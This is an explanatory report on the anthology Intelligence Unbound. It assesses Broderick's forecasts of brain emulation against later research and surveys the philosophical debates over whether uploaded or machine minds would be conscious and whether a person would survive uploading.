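# Russell Blackford on Uploaded and Machine Minds

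## What is Intelligence Unbound, and what did its editors expect?

Russell Blackford (born 1954) is an Australian philosopher, literary critic and novelist. He and the Australian writer Damien Broderick edited *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection of essays about machines with minds of their own and about mind uploading, the idea that a person's mind could move from the brain to computer hardware. Each editor wrote an introduction. Broderick calculates a rough date in his, and Blackford begins with another man's prediction and asks how much to believe it.

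### The editors

Blackford took up academic philosophy after doing various other work. In *Introducing myself and philosophy*, published in The Conversation, he describes a "somewhat tortuous career" in universities, the Australian public service, industrial relations and legal practice. He has two doctorates, one in English literature from the University of Newcastle in New South Wales and one in philosophy from Monash University, according to *Russell Blackford*, a note he wrote as a podcast guest. His 2009 Monash thesis is titled "The philosophy of human enhancement", where enhancement means using technology to raise human capacities above their normal range. He holds an honorary post at Newcastle. From 2008 to 2021 he ran the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, now called the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*.

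He also writes fiction, including a trilogy of novels published in 2002 and 2003 and set in the world of the *Terminator* films, where an artificial intelligence makes war on humanity. *Humanity Enhanced*, his book on genetic choice, came out in the same year as *Intelligence Unbound*. Most of his later books are about morals and politics, among them *The Mystery of Moral Authority* (2016), *The Tyranny of Opinion* (2018) and *How We Became Post-Liberal* (2023). *Science Fiction and the Moral Imagination* (2017) is the later book closest to this report's subject.

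Broderick's doctorate from Deakin University is in the literary theory of the sciences and the arts, and by 2014 he had written or edited about 60 books, including prize-winning novels. The contributor notes to *Intelligence Unbound* describe his book *The Spike* (1997, revised 2001) as the first general treatment of the Singularity, a predicted period of technological change so fast that nobody can foresee what follows it. Blackford published a short study of Broderick's fiction in 1998, and the two edited a second collection together, *Philosophy's Future*, in 2017.

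### The book and its vocabulary

After its two introductions, the book has 21 chapters by philosophers, AI researchers, neuroscientists and science fiction writers, followed by an afterword by the bioethicist Linda MacDonald Glenn. Broderick promises that the book privileges no single viewpoint, and the editors did include opposing views. David Chalmers, the philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, has a chapter on uploading taken from a 2010 paper, and the next chapter is a "counter-analysis" by the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci. Nicholas Agar argues on grounds of self-interest that uploading would be irrational. Iain Thomson and James Bodington argue against immortality altogether.

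Still, the sceptics are in the minority. Several chapters take uploading more or less for granted and discuss what would follow. Joe Strout, for instance, writes about its practical consequences, and the economist Robin Hanson about what life as a copied mind would be like. Some contributors had also made the cause their career. Max More was running Alcor, a life-extension foundation, and Randal Koene had founded Carboncopies, an organisation to promote the copying of brains.

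The contributors share a vocabulary for discussing uploading. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways to upload a mind: surgeons or machines could replace the brain part by part over time, or a scanner could read the brain and load the result into a computer. A whole brain emulation is a computer system that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to produce the same mental functioning. Broderick treats "uploading" and "whole brain emulation" as competing names for the same process, though scientists can pursue emulation without aiming to transfer a person.

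*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" in a stronger sense than "simulation", reserving it for a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory trace or report that there was none.

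A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly every intellectual task. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to raise human capacities and lengthen life, perhaps until people become posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of humans today. Blackford calls it a "burgeoning young culture" and says the editors looked for contributors there, among other places.

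### Broderick's sum

In his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound*, Broderick expects "genuinely intelligent machines" within the next 25 to 100 years (about 2039 to 2114) and expects them to surpass the highest levels of human ability. He says the wait is partly because the brain has far more raw computing power than the fastest computer. He cites an experiment on Japan's K supercomputer in which, by his account, scientists took 40 minutes to simulate 1 percent of one second of human brain activity.

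The simulation took forty minutes to reproduce one second of activity in a hundredth of the brain, so it ran 2,400 times slower than life. Simulating the whole brain in real time would therefore take 240,000 times as much computer power, which Broderick rounds to a quarter of a million. Eighteen doublings would increase power about 262,000 times. On his version of Moore's law, computer power doubles every year and a half, so eighteen doublings take 27 years, and he writes "perhaps 30 more years". That points to the early 2040s. He adds in a note that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, and at that pace the wait would be 36 years.

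His account makes the experiment sound more impressive than it was. According to *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), a press release from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, the team simulated 1.73 billion nerve cells joined by 10.4 trillion synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells act on one another. The network had roughly the right kind of parts, but the researchers connected the cells at random rather than copying anyone's brain. They wanted to find the limits of their software and of the K computer, and did not expect to learn anything new about the brain.

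The calculation also conflates size and speed. A computer a hundred times as powerful as K could in principle hold a network as big as a whole brain and run it slowly, taking 40 minutes to simulate each second. That would take fewer than seven doublings, or about ten years. This roughly matches the forecast of Markus Diesmann, who led the K team. He said that exascale computers, a hundred times as fast as K, would be able to simulate the whole brain, cell by cell and synapse by synapse, and that he hoped to see such computers within a decade. Broderick quotes this forecast right after his own without mentioning that the two are twenty years apart. The extra twenty years are the time needed to reach the speed of a living brain.

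Diesmann was roughly right. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the usual estimates for a human brain, on LineShine, an exascale supercomputer in Shenzhen. They report that an earlier group had already reached 86 billion neurons with about half as many synapses. K's network had 2 percent of the brain's neurons and 10 percent of its synapses by these estimates, so Broderick's "1 percent" depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses. This hardly affects his date, because a tenfold error in the starting figure shifts it by only five years.

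The wiring matters much more, and the sum leaves it out. Feng and colleagues worked from magnetic resonance images, which show the brain's regions and the pathways between them. Their program then generated the individual synapses by rule, without mapping those of any actual person. Faster computers would let them run the same model faster but would not make it a model of a particular person's brain.

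### Blackford on prophets

Blackford opens his half of the argument with Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that culture and intelligence would soon belong to ever more capable machines, our "artificial progeny", while the role of biological bodies rapidly shrank. Either the machines would supersede us or we would become them, since people would rather transform themselves than be left behind. In *Robot* (1999), he imagined an ecology of ex-humans, or "Exes", seeking their destinies in space.

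Blackford sets this out with some relish, then asks whether anything like it is plausible and urges caution. He cites the chapter by Stuart Armstrong and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, then researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who checked how past predictions about AI had turned out. Blackford reports that the forecasters had little success and that experts did hardly better than anyone else. Armstrong and ÓhÉigeartaigh recommend clearer models, testable predictions, and less confidence.

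Broderick's sum has the merit of showing every step, so anyone with a calculator can find where it goes wrong. His range of 25 to 100 years is harder to test, because nobody could show it to be too optimistic before 2114.

Blackford also says that change can creep up on people, and he turns to two contributors who expect a great deal of it. Michael Anissimov, a futurist, thinks AI will improve sharply and suddenly once powerful AI systems join the research. Koene, a neuroscientist, describes current work on the structure and functioning of the brain. He expects uploading by whole brain emulation within the next few decades, and breakthroughs in the large-scale mapping of brain activity sooner. Blackford calls Koene's account "expert and detailed" but does not ask how reliable an expert's forecast is, even though he had said a paragraph earlier that experts on AI had forecast about as badly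 as everyone else. That finding may not apply to Koene, who works in a different field, but Koene was also campaigning for the uploading he predicted.

Blackford himself names no year here. He says only that many people "perhaps" share a sense that everything is about to change. He is interested in whether the machines would have sensations, emotions and desires, and he thinks much of the charm is gone without them.

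### The forecasts in 2026

Machine intelligence has since advanced quickly without relying on brain scans. The leading AI systems of 2026 are models trained on enormous quantities of text and other data. Max Schons, who led the work on the 2025 survey of brain emulation, explains in Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) that language models can replicate certain aspects of human behaviour but do not process information with the architecture of a human brain. Broderick had given the brain's lead in computing power as one reason why intelligent machines had not arrived. Because developers have made so much progress without simulating a brain, his calculation now applies only to uploading. He had allowed for something of the sort when he wrote that scientists might find better ways to do the job on leaner computers.

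Emulation has moved more slowly, and the good results come from small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has the longest record. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten wiring diagrams of its nervous system, and models with a simulated body now reproduce some basic behaviours. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons reports sceptics' complaint that scientists have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. One reason is that emulation needs recordings of the living cells as well as a wiring diagram, and researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once.

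The most prominent current example is the fruit fly, which has some 140,000 neurons. In September 2026 Google Research announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far, in *A connectomics milestone*. Within days people were posting videos of the "fly" playing computer games, and the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault responded that "we have not uploaded flies". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) explains that the map gives the number of connections between any two neurons, but a modeller still has to guess or fit the strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell. The simplest fly model gives every neuron identical settings. Models like this do predict some of the fly's neural responses in feeding and grooming, which is a real achievement, but they are far from reproducing a whole fly.

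Lifelike movement is poor evidence of a faithful copy, as a deliberately absurd experiment showed. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to turn the output of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The result walked very much like a fly. Since worms have no legs, the skill can only have come from the training. Most of us would be tempted to judge an uploaded friend by behaviour alone, and we could make the same mistake with far more at stake.

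Only small pieces of mammalian brains have been densely mapped. In November 2025 the Allen Institute, a medical research organisation in Seattle, described a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. Dueweke (2025), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, calls it one of the largest and most detailed of any animal. But the largest piece of mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped is a cubic millimetre. The largest mapped piece of human brain is about the same volume, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. It contains roughly 16,000 cells, and by the time of the 2025 survey people had fully checked the tracing of 104 of them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $100 per neuron in recent work on larval zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the original worm. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion,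 and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

Broderick had also put some hope in the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that began in 2013 to work towards a complete virtual brain. Two years after it ended, Zanichelli and colleagues still placed human brain emulation at the proof-of-concept stage.

Researchers in the field still predict dates despite this. The Allen Institute reports that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in "a few decades". In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations* (2025), Jun Igarashi extrapolated from trends in supercomputing, brain mapping and the recording of brain activity, and got about 2034 for a mouse, about 2044 for a marmoset and probably later than 2044 for a human. Igarashi had worked on the K computer simulation, and his earliest date for a human brain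 is within a year or two of the date Broderick got by a single multiplication from that simulation. The agreement is probably luck, given how much the multiplication left out. Koene's 2014 forecast of a few decades has not failed, because that time has not yet passed, but twelve years later specialists still estimate a few decades.

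## Could a computer have a mind?

In his introduction to *Intelligence Unbound*, Blackford asks whether a computer could have conscious experiences, and much of his answer is conditional. Chalmers explains consciousness by saying that there is something it is like to be us, to see, hear, feel and think. An emulation could match a human brain cell for cell and still feel nothing. A complete physical description of a mouse does not tell anyone what it is like to be that mouse, or whether it is like anything at all, and no existing instrument could settle the question.

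### Lions and tornadoes

Blackford starts from the view, which he says most philosophers of mind hold, that thought and sensation depend causally on the structure and functioning of the nervous system. How they do so is a mystery. He asks, for example, what about the organisation of the reader's brain makes it true that the reader believes lions are carnivores.

Perhaps we have minds because our brains perform a kind of computation. If so, a quite different physical system could perform the same computation and have the same mental states. This is functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Blackford uses the term "functional isomorph" for a system of different material whose parts stand in the same causal relations as the parts of the original. If functionalism is right, an isomorph of your brain would have your sensations and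 desires, and would be puzzled when you would be.

A mind may instead depend on something other than computation, such as the brain's physical composition or the physical products of its activity. If so, a computer model of a brain is like a computer model of a tornado, which can't knock down a house, however accurate it is, because it produces no fast-moving air. Blackford treats "simulation is not replication" as a general truth. Minds would be an exception only if computation is all that a mind requires.

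The tornado comparison illustrates what would follow if computation were not enough for a mind, but it doesn't establish that computation is not enough. There are equally good examples on the other side. Chalmers points out that a simulated rainstorm is not wet but a simulated computer is a computer. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference by what a simulation leaves out. Programmers who simulate a hurricane keep the mathematical relations and discard the wind and water, which are essential to a hurricane. Programmers who simulate a desktop calculator discard the plastic and the circuits, but the result still adds two and two. We already know that a tornado's force comes from moving air, but nobody knows what the capacity to feel depends on, so the comparison assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

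### Searle on meaning

As Blackford reports it, the American philosopher John Searle argues that a computer's output is not about anything until someone with a mind interprets it. Suppose a program prints a column of numbers. They might be rainfall figures or exam marks, and nothing inside the machine makes them one or the other. Your belief about lions, by contrast, is about lions whether or not anybody reads it off your brain. Searle concludes that the information processing of digital computers cannot by itself cause beliefs, sensations or thoughts, which he counts as biological phenomena, along with digestion and the secretion of bile.

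If Searle is right, the calculator example supports functionalism less than it seemed to. On his view, a calculator just switches electric currents, and this counts as adding two and two only because people read the marks on its display as numbers.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, accept part of this. They grant that an observer with a clever enough code could describe almost any physical system as performing almost any computation, so the fact that such a description fits shows nothing by itself. They propose testing what happens when someone disturbs the system. If altering one state changes the later states in the way the computation requires, across the whole range of relevant inputs and disturbances, then the structure belongs to the machine and not to the observer.

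An emulated brain might well pass that test, because the states that represent one neuron would cause changes in the states that represent its neighbours, however anyone interpreted them. This is a good answer to the objection that computation exists only in an observer's interpretation. It does not show that any of those states is about lions, and it leaves open whether they feel like anything.

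### One neuron at a time

Chalmers makes the book's fullest case for functionalism. He admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but points out that we have no idea how a mass of neurons could be conscious either, and yet it is. He knows of no difference in principle that would let brains but not computers have experiences, so he thinks we should assume by default that both can.

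He then imagines tiny robots entering a person's brain and gradually replacing its neurons. Each robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to do what it does, and takes its place once the copy is good enough. The new part responds to its neighbours exactly as the old one did, so the person behaves exactly as before and, when asked, still claims to be conscious. The robots continue until no biological neurons remain. Chalmers sees three possibilities for the person's consciousness during this process: it vanished suddenly, it faded, or it stayed.

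Suppose consciousness vanished when the robots replaced one particular component. We can then imagine them replacing that component in ten smaller steps. Either consciousness fades over those steps or it disappears at one of them, and we can divide that step too. Eventually, either consciousness fades or replacing a single neuron, or even part of one, ends a person's whole inner life. Chalmers finds the second possibility extremely unlikely.

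If consciousness fades, there are stages in between. At one of them the person might still hear but have no visual experience, or might see only in black and white. Yet they would behave as always, name colours correctly and swear that nothing had changed. They would be conscious but hopelessly wrong about their own consciousness, with no other sign of confusion. Chalmers finds this implausible as well. The third possibility remains, that consciousness stays throughout, in which case the fully replaced brain is conscious. He thinks an extension of the argument strongly suggests that its experiences would also be the same in kind as the original's. He calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causes have the same conscious states.

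The patient's testimony doesn't support the argument, because the set-up guarantees that the patient will say "I feel fine" whether or not they still feel anything. The argument depends instead on Chalmers's judgement that nobody could be so badly wrong about their own experience, and a determined opponent can deny that. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), considers this the strongest argument for the view that consciousness does not depend on any particular material, but he thinks it can be resisted.

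Chalmers is more convincing when he predicts what people would believe. Once friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and are behaving normally, he says, few of us will seriously think they are not conscious. That is surely right, but people also grow attached to much simpler machines. In 2002 the philosopher Robert Sparrow criticized the robot pets then on sale, such as Sony's dog AIBO. He argued that lonely or elderly owners could get most of the promised benefits only by deluding themselves that the robot was a real animal. He called this a morally deplorable sentimentality and a breach of a weak duty to see the world accurately. He concluded that designing and making the robots was unethical to the extent that it encouraged the delusion.

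Blackford replied in "Robots and Reality" (2012). He agreed that there is something wrong with a life spent in ignorance of important truths, but he thought that people already indulge in plenty of minor sentimentality, that fondness for robot pets is more of the same, and that we should be lenient about it. Rodogno later denied, in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, that these attachments involve sentimentality at all. Blackford's leniency concerns a harmless indulgence, so it doesn't settle the case Chalmers has in mind, where a mistake in either direction would be grave. We might treat a conscious person as a gadget, or let a friend's consciousness end while the body kept talking.

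### Pigliucci's reply

In his "counter-analysis", Pigliucci attacks the idea that the mind is a kind of computation, and then the idea that anyone could build a functional isomorph. In a commentary on the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher found the second attack much stronger than the first.

Pigliucci argues against the computational theory of mind by appealing to Jerry Fodor, one of its founders. Fodor came to think that only the mind's specialised "modular" processes are computational in a strong sense, and that "global" ones are not. Pigliucci counts consciousness among the global ones. Danaher objects that this is little more than an appeal to authority, because Pigliucci gives none of Fodor's reasons and ignores Steven Pinker's published reply to them.

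Pigliucci also says that enthusiasts misread the Church–Turing thesis, a principle in the theory of computation. The thesis says that a simple idealised computer, called a Turing machine, can carry out any procedure that can be written as purely mechanical rules. It does not follow that a Turing machine can do whatever any physical machine can do, and the brain might be a physical machine that can do more. Danaher answers that supporters of uploading need not insist on an ordinary digital computer. But that concedes a lot, since most people who hope to be uploaded have digital computers in mind. A reader gives a better answer in the comments under *Massimo Pigliucci's pessimistic view of mind uploading*, a blog post on the chapter, by pointing out that nobody has found an uncomputable problem that human brains can solve. Chalmers had already said that if neurons behave in ways no computer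 could reproduce, a computer cannot be a functional isomorph of a brain.

The second attack begins with Pigliucci's point that a simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar, his counterpart to the tornado example. The blogger replies that a brain's output is bodily movement, and that a simulated brain connected to suitable machinery could produce real movement. This is true of movement, but we still don't know whether experience is more like movement or more like sugar.

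Pigliucci has a stronger point about materials. Neurons have to grow, form synapses, and release and respond to chemical signals, so "not just any chemical will do", as he puts it in a passage Danaher quotes. He makes a comparison with life, since only carbon and possibly silicon form molecules complex enough for it. We can find out only by experiment whether silicon neurons would work as well as carbon ones. Danaher agrees that we do not know which parts of the brain's machinery a copy would need. We can build a mechanical heart because we can observe from outside everything a heart has to do, but we cannot observe consciousness that way.

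As Danaher presents the argument, its conclusion is that conscious uploads are impossible. That is too strong, because not knowing how to build something does not make it impossible. The point about materials also doesn't undermine the reasoning of the replacement argument, in which Chalmers assumes perfect substitutes, but it does make it doubtful whether that argument applies to anything engineers could make. Real substitutes would differ from neurons in ways that their makers judged unimportant, and those judgments could be wrong.

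### What Blackford adds

Chalmers describes his opponents as holding that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Pigliucci objects that this is not their view, and Blackford agrees. Biological theorists, he explains, deny that a machine could think and be conscious merely by doing the information processing that a digital computer can do. They do not deny that causal structure matters, or strictly rule out conscious systems that are not alive. They allow that some unknown kind of physical system might have causal powers like the brain's. Danaher's example of a mechanical heart illustrates the distinction. Such a heart can pump blood without containing living tissue, but a program that models a heart cannot pump blood.

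Blackford makes the biological view more reasonable, then objects that it "leaves a mystery" about what is crucial in the brain. If some other material might do, then being made of living cells is not essential, and the biological theorist should be able to say what is. He adds that it is unclear why thought or sensation should need any particular material. He contrasts this with a simulated tornado, which we know lacks air moving at speed, whereas nobody has named the ingredient that an emulated brain would lack.

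This is a fair challenge, but far from a refutation. Sailors knew that lemons cured scurvy long before anyone isolated vitamin C, and it would have been a mistake to conclude in the meantime that lemons had no special ingredient. Functionalists also have something to explain, because they say that organisation is what matters but disagree about how much of it matters. Kanai and Ma had earlier defined a system's functional states purely by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. They now think this was incomplete, because it makes a brain equivalent to a gigantic lookup table, which stores a response for every possible series of inputs. Their new definition also includes internal mechanisms, but they leave the question of which ones count to other theories.

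Blackford's objection brings him close to Chalmers, who also sees no principled reason to favour neurons. Chalmers adds that functionalist theories are nearer the truth, but Blackford's objection does not by itself imply this. It commits him only to thinking that the biological theorists have not made their case, which someone with no theory of consciousness could also think. Blackford had also voiced reservations about conscious AI in 2006.

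### Broderick's locomotive

Broderick is less troubled by the possibility that the machines will feel nothing. He says they may not be conscious, or at least not as we are. The locomotive, or "Iron Horse", did not resemble a horse, but it pulled heavier loads and did not tire. A submarine is not much like a whale, but it dives deeper. IBM's Watson beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without "a jitter of anxiety". Blackford agrees that machines without consciousness might solve problems that have defeated us.

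Later developments lend Broderick some support here. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) describes broad scientific agreement that today's AI systems are not conscious, although they reproduce many human abilities and have arguably passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. If the scientists are right, some machines are already intelligent without being conscious.

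Broderick is much more confident about uploads. He lists their consciousness among the open questions, but he also writes that a simulated "you", once connected to the right senses and limbs, will "surely" feel like a person. He argues from materialism that the mind is nothing but the workings of the physical brain and its bodily extensions, so nothing prevents us from copying it into another material. That conclusion does not follow. Digestion is nothing but the workings of the gut, yet nobody expects a computer to digest food. Searle also thinks that the mind is the work of the physical brain, and he doubts for that very reason that a program could have one.

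### Where the dispute stands

Twelve years on, the two sides hold much the same positions, though they state them more exactly. On the functionalist side, Kanai and Ma argue that calling a system a "simulation" does not show that it isn't conscious. In their view, anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious must identify the relevant causal structure it lacks. Blackford made nearly the same demand in 2014. Their positive conclusion, like Blackford's argument, is conditional: if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, then any system that really has the same organisation has the same conscious properties. They do not claim that present computers have that organisation.

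On the other side, Alexander Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that AI can simulate consciousness but that running the right program could never make it conscious. His reason is close to Searle's. He argues that computation is a description that depends on a "mapmaker", a being with experiences who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that computation requires a mind and so cannot produce one. Lerchner allows that an artificial, non-biological system might be conscious, but only because of its physical constitution. Blackford attributed the same concession to Searle and Pigliucci.

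Chandaria and colleagues have tried to measure how much the choice between such views affects the estimated probability that a system is conscious. They built a statistical model that combines evidence about a system with the reader's confidence in rival theories of consciousness, and applied it to current language models. A sceptic's assumptions gave a probability below 1 percent and an optimist's gave roughly 80 percent. They warn that this spread shows how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and is not an established range for the true probability.

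## Would you survive being uploaded?

Even if functionalism is true and an uploaded mind would be conscious, it might not be your mind. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Being exactly like you therefore isn't enough to make an upload you. Philosophers call this the problem of personal identity: what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time?

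Broderick puts the question to a reader who is dying of an incurable disorder. Nora, a hypothetical patient in that position, has a few weeks to live, and her clinic can offer the three kinds of uploading that Chalmers describes. Nondestructive uploading would use a scanner fine enough to record the activity of her nerve cells and synapses from outside, leaving her as she was. (Chalmers says no such scanner is on the horizon.) In destructive uploading, technicians would freeze her brain, analyse it layer by layer, and load a model of its cells and connections into a computer. Gradual uploading would use the tiny robots from Chalmers's replacement argument.

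### The scan that leaves her alive

Nora tries the nondestructive scan first. She gets out of the scanner as ill as before, and a computer in the next room now runs an upload who remembers lying down in the scanner. She will naturally say that she is Nora and that the upload is a copy. Chalmers tells this story about "BioDave" and "DigiDave", and thinks it natural to hold that BioDave keeps Dave's friends and possessions because BioDave is Dave.

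He builds the pessimistic argument on this. If the upload isn't Dave when the brain survives, it's hard to see why it would be Dave when the technicians destroy the brain, since the computer holds the same thing in both cases. Nora's second offer differs from her first only in what happens to the woman in the scanner, and killing her seems unlikely to turn a copy into the original.

Pigliucci thinks this settles the matter. His example is the transporter in *Star Trek*, which he thinks kills Captain Kirk every time Kirk steps into it. In his chapter for *Intelligence Unbound*, he argues that if destructive uploading differs from non-destructive uploading only in destroying the original, it must be suicide, or murder. Danaher, in his commentary for IEET, complains that Chalmers had already made the same argument and that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading, the case in which Chalmers was most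 hopeful. Both complaints are fair, but neither shows that Nora would survive if the clinic has only the destructive machine.

An optimist can start from the widely held view that psychological continuity keeps a person in existence. As the philosopher Eric Olson explains it, your mental properties today resemble yesterday's and were caused by them. An upload's mental properties would resemble Nora's and be caused by hers, so on this view the person in the computer would be Nora. Biological theories instead require her brain or body to survive. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34 percent accepted or leaned towards a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one. The survey didn't cover uploading, but when asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate from new matter, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards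 death.

The first scan is a problem for the psychological view, because two people are then continuous with the old Nora and they can't both be her. On a "closest-continuer" theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. Nora is therefore the one with the original body while that body lives, and the upload once it is gone. But suppose the technicians tell the upload that they have destroyed the brain, when in fact the machine jammed and Nora is asleep next door. On this theory the upload is not Nora, though it would have been if the machine had worked. Whether somebody is Nora shouldn't depend on the state of a machine in another room, and Chalmers expects some people to reject the theory for this kind of reason.

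He thinks an optimist does better to treat the scan as a case of fission, as if surgeons had separated the two halves of a brain and each half went on working in its own body. The British philosopher Derek Parfit held that neither of the resulting people is identical to the original, but that the original stands to both in the relation that matters in survival. If uploading is like this, then what matters to Nora does continue in the computer, even after the nondestructive scan. That is little comfort to the woman in the hospital bed, who is one of the two survivors and is about to die.

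### Part by part

Chalmers's optimistic argument begins with the third offer. Surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job, and a month later they replace another 1 percent. After 100 months, none of his biological brain is left. It is hard to believe that Dave stopped existing in any one of those months. If Dave after each month is the same person as Dave the month before, then the fully uploaded Dave is the original Dave, because if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

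Someone could reply that one of the replacements killed Dave, but Chalmers can again divide the steps down to single neurons, and neurons die in all of us every day. Someone could also say that survival comes in degrees and Dave dies gradually. Chalmers answers that the matter in our brains is always being replaced, so the same reasoning would suggest that we are all gradually dying already.

A hundred months is more than eight years, and Nora has only weeks, so she needs the next stage of the argument, in which Chalmers speeds up the process. If the robots work over several hours while she stays awake, her consciousness continues as a single stream from start to finish, which he takes as very strong evidence that she remains the same person throughout. He then shortens the process to minutes, and then to seconds. At the limit, the machine replaces the whole brain at once, which is instant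 destructive uploading. If Nora survives the slow version, and speed makes no difference in principle, she also survives the instant one.

Chalmers has one argument that Nora would survive destructive uploading and another that she would not, and he isn't sure which is right. His instincts favour survival, but he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure himself. He is "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, and he would be happy to undergo it.

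Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider, in their chapter of *Intelligence Unbound*, dispute that this option is safe. They find considerable reason to doubt that anyone would survive instant destructive uploading, and they hold that exactly the same issues arise when the process is gradual. In effect they reverse Chalmers's last step, which is that if slow uploading works, fast uploading works too. Anyone who accepts that step and is convinced that fast uploading kills must conclude that slow uploading also kills. The neuroscientist Koene and his co-author Wiley argued in 2016 that either both methods work or neither does, but they were defending scan-and-copy against people who trust only gradual replacement. The claim that speed makes no difference therefore implies that Nora would survive both procedures or neither, but it doesn't settle which.

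A later paper, *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, rejects the claim. Nearly everyone accepts that an ordinary object can survive the gradual replacement of its parts, and the rate of replacement matters. A ship whose owners replace one plank a year remains the same ship, but a new ship built to the old plans is a different one. The paper explains the difference by "immanent causation", in which a thing's own earlier states bring about its later ones. During gradual replacement, the state of Nora's brain at one moment largely produces its state at the next. In the destructive procedure, a scanner and a computer largely produce the later state.

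This gives Nora a reason to prefer the robots, and it weakens the step from slow to fast that Chalmers's optimism about destructive uploading depends on. But if speed matters, a process that is safe over eight years may not be safe over an afternoon, and nobody can tell her at what speed it becomes dangerous. Chalmers doubts how far we can generalise from ships to people. We seem to have some choice about what to call the rebuilt ship, but not about whether Nora wakes up.

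### Blackford at the age of four

Blackford's introduction to *Intelligence Unbound* has sections headed "Into the machine…?" and "Personal identity and survival". The publisher's free extract ends before both sections and doesn't show whether he thought an upload would be the original person.

Blackford discusses identity over time in *A Transhuman Future*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine. The essay mentions mind uploading only as an "extreme variation" on the idea of becoming posthuman. When he turns to identity, he asks whether he would eventually stop being the person he is now if he lived for thousands of years. Perhaps, he suggests, we should think of this as we think of growing up. He is very different from the boy he was at four and remembers little of that time, yet nobody denies that the boy survived and became the man. Blackford leaves the question open, though the example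 plainly favours survival.

Blackford's childhood is a good example of how someone can survive an enormous change of character and the loss of most early memories, so long as each stage of life grows out of the last. Nora's upload, by contrast, might have all her memories and habits, and differ from her less than Blackford at fifty differs from Blackford at forty-nine. She wants to know whether that likeness is enough. Blackford's childhood doesn't settle this, because no one copied the boy, so there was never a question of which of two people was him. The comparison fits gradual uploading better, since there too one continuing thing changes bit by bit, but Blackford doesn't apply it to any kind of uploading.

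Broderick tries to extend a similar argument. He says the atoms in our cells are always being replaced, and asks whether we should object if the mind moves from one kind of constantly replaced matter to another. But our atoms are replaced a few at a time inside a working body. That resembles what the robots do, but it gives Nora no reason to trust the scanner.

Blackford also asked, in the subtitle of his 2004 essay "Try the Blue Pill", what is wrong with life in a simulation. That question bears on whether an upload would have a good life, but not on whether the life would be Nora's.

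### A person as a play

Walker thinks both sides are partly right. His argument in *Personal Identity and Uploading* (2011), an earlier version of his chapter that appeared in Blackford's journal, relies on a distinction between types and tokens. If "the" appears twenty times on a page, those are twenty tokens of one type, the word "the". *Hamlet* is also a type. Shakespeare's manuscript is long gone, but we can still read the play, and two people with different copies are reading the same play. Walker holds that a person is also a type and can have many tokens, each of which is a particular body. On this view, when the clinic scans and destroys Nora, one token of Nora ends and another begins, while the type continues.

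The distinction between types and tokens handles the case of two Noras well. After the nondestructive scan, both are tokens of the same type, but only the woman in the bed is also the same token as before, so she has the better claim to Nora's house. If the clinic made a thousand uploads, none of them would have to be the real one.

Walker also gives a reason why the type should matter to us. In his thought experiment, powerful aliens tell you that within twelve hours you will have a massive stroke, which you will survive without much of your memory and intelligence. They can make a perfect replica of you without the faulty arteries, but only one of you may survive. Most people Walker has asked would rather it were the replica, since it keeps more of what is important about them. He stipulates that the choice is purely selfish and that you would prefer life after the stroke to death, so he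 argues that the only remaining explanation for choosing the replica is that you expect to survive as the replica. This evidence is slight. Walker admits as much about a similar survey of his friends and students, most of whom would not step into a teletransporter. People may also find it hard to choose as selfishly as he instructs.

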